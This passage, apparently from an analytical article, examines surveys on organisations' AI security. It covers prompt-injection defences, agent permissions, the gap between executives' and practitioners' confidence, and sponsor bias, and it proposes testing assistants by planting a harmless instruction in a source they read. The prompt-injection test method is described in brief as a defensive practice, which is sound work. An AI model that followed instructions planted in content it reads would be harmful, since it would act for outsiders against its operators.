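The two IANS figures probably differ because some organisations tested once but did not make testing routine. In the same survey, 37 per cent said testing wasn't currently a priority, and 19 per cent had defences against prompt injection. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* describes the remaining 71 per cent as organisations that "haven't tested their AI systems at all". That overstates the finding, because a company could have checked every permission on its assistant without attacking it.

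No published survey seems to ask directly whether an organisation has planted injected content in a source its assistant reads. The term "adversarial testing" could include this, but it could also mean only that someone typed hostile questions into the company's chatbot. It would be better to ask whether anyone has planted a harmless instruction in such a source in the past year, how many times they ran the test, and how often the assistant tried to follow the instruction. Respondents could answer from a test report, and an answer of "never" would also be informative.

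### Confidence in place of tests

Many surveys have no test results to draw on, so they ask how confident people feel. In EMA's survey, 94 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave new agents just the access their task required. Some of the others may have reduced the access later, but it is hard to see how most of the 94 per cent could know that their agents had no excess access.

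Answers also vary with the respondent's role. In a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the cybersecurity company Heimdal (2026), 29 per cent of US executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7 per cent of the practitioners who managed that risk. The gap was smaller in the UK, where the figures were 18 and 11 per cent.

These are opinions, and an executive may have a different idea of what "under control" means. A Ponemon Institute survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners, sponsored by the software company OpenText, is more troubling because it asked whether organisations had particular controls. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65 per cent of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to misuse leading to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35 per cent of staff and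 technicians. Unless the two groups work at very different companies, either many executives believe in controls that don't exist, or many staff don't know about controls they are supposed to use.

Low concern is also weak evidence of safety. In Heimdal's UK sample, 56 per cent of teams with full visibility into AI use named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27 per cent of teams with no visibility. IANS seems to have found the opposite. CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10, while those with weak programmes rated it at 7.8. The findings could both be true if more visibility reveals problems and more controls make people feel safer. But the CISOs rated both their own programmes and risk, so the IANS result doesn't show that mature programmes stopped more attacks.

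### Who pays for the answers

Sponsors can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because they can choose the questions. Cequence sells software that checks an agent's permission at the moment it acts, and EMA's survey found that only 34 per cent of organisations do this. Cequence's technology chief called the problem the "exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". Pentera sells automated security testing, and its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) calls adversarial testing "a necessity". Both companies may be right, but neither had much reason to ask whether a free change to a setting would have been enough.

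IANS makes a similar complaint about vendors' data and presents its own survey as the view of buyers. It has less to gain from any one product, although it sells advice to CISOs and its partner, Artico Search, recruits them. Its press release still needs checking, because it reports that 9 per cent of pessimistic CISOs and 41 per cent of optimistic ones have an understaffed team, "a 38-point gap". Those figures are 32 points apart and would make the optimists more likely to be understaffed, which contradicts the release's argument. The first figure was probably meant to be 79, which would make the gap 38 points.

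The AI Security Decisions Report is easier to check because Zeltser and Yu published the survey questions, the numbers behind every finding and the data. Their matrix is free, so they have no product to sell with the report, but they have an interest in showing that people need the matrix.

A company can run the most useful of these comparisons on itself in an afternoon. It can separately ask the executive responsible for an assistant and the administrator who runs it which outsiders can write to the sources it reads, which of its actions need approval and when someone last tested it. Where their answers differ, the company can check them against the assistant's settings and test records.
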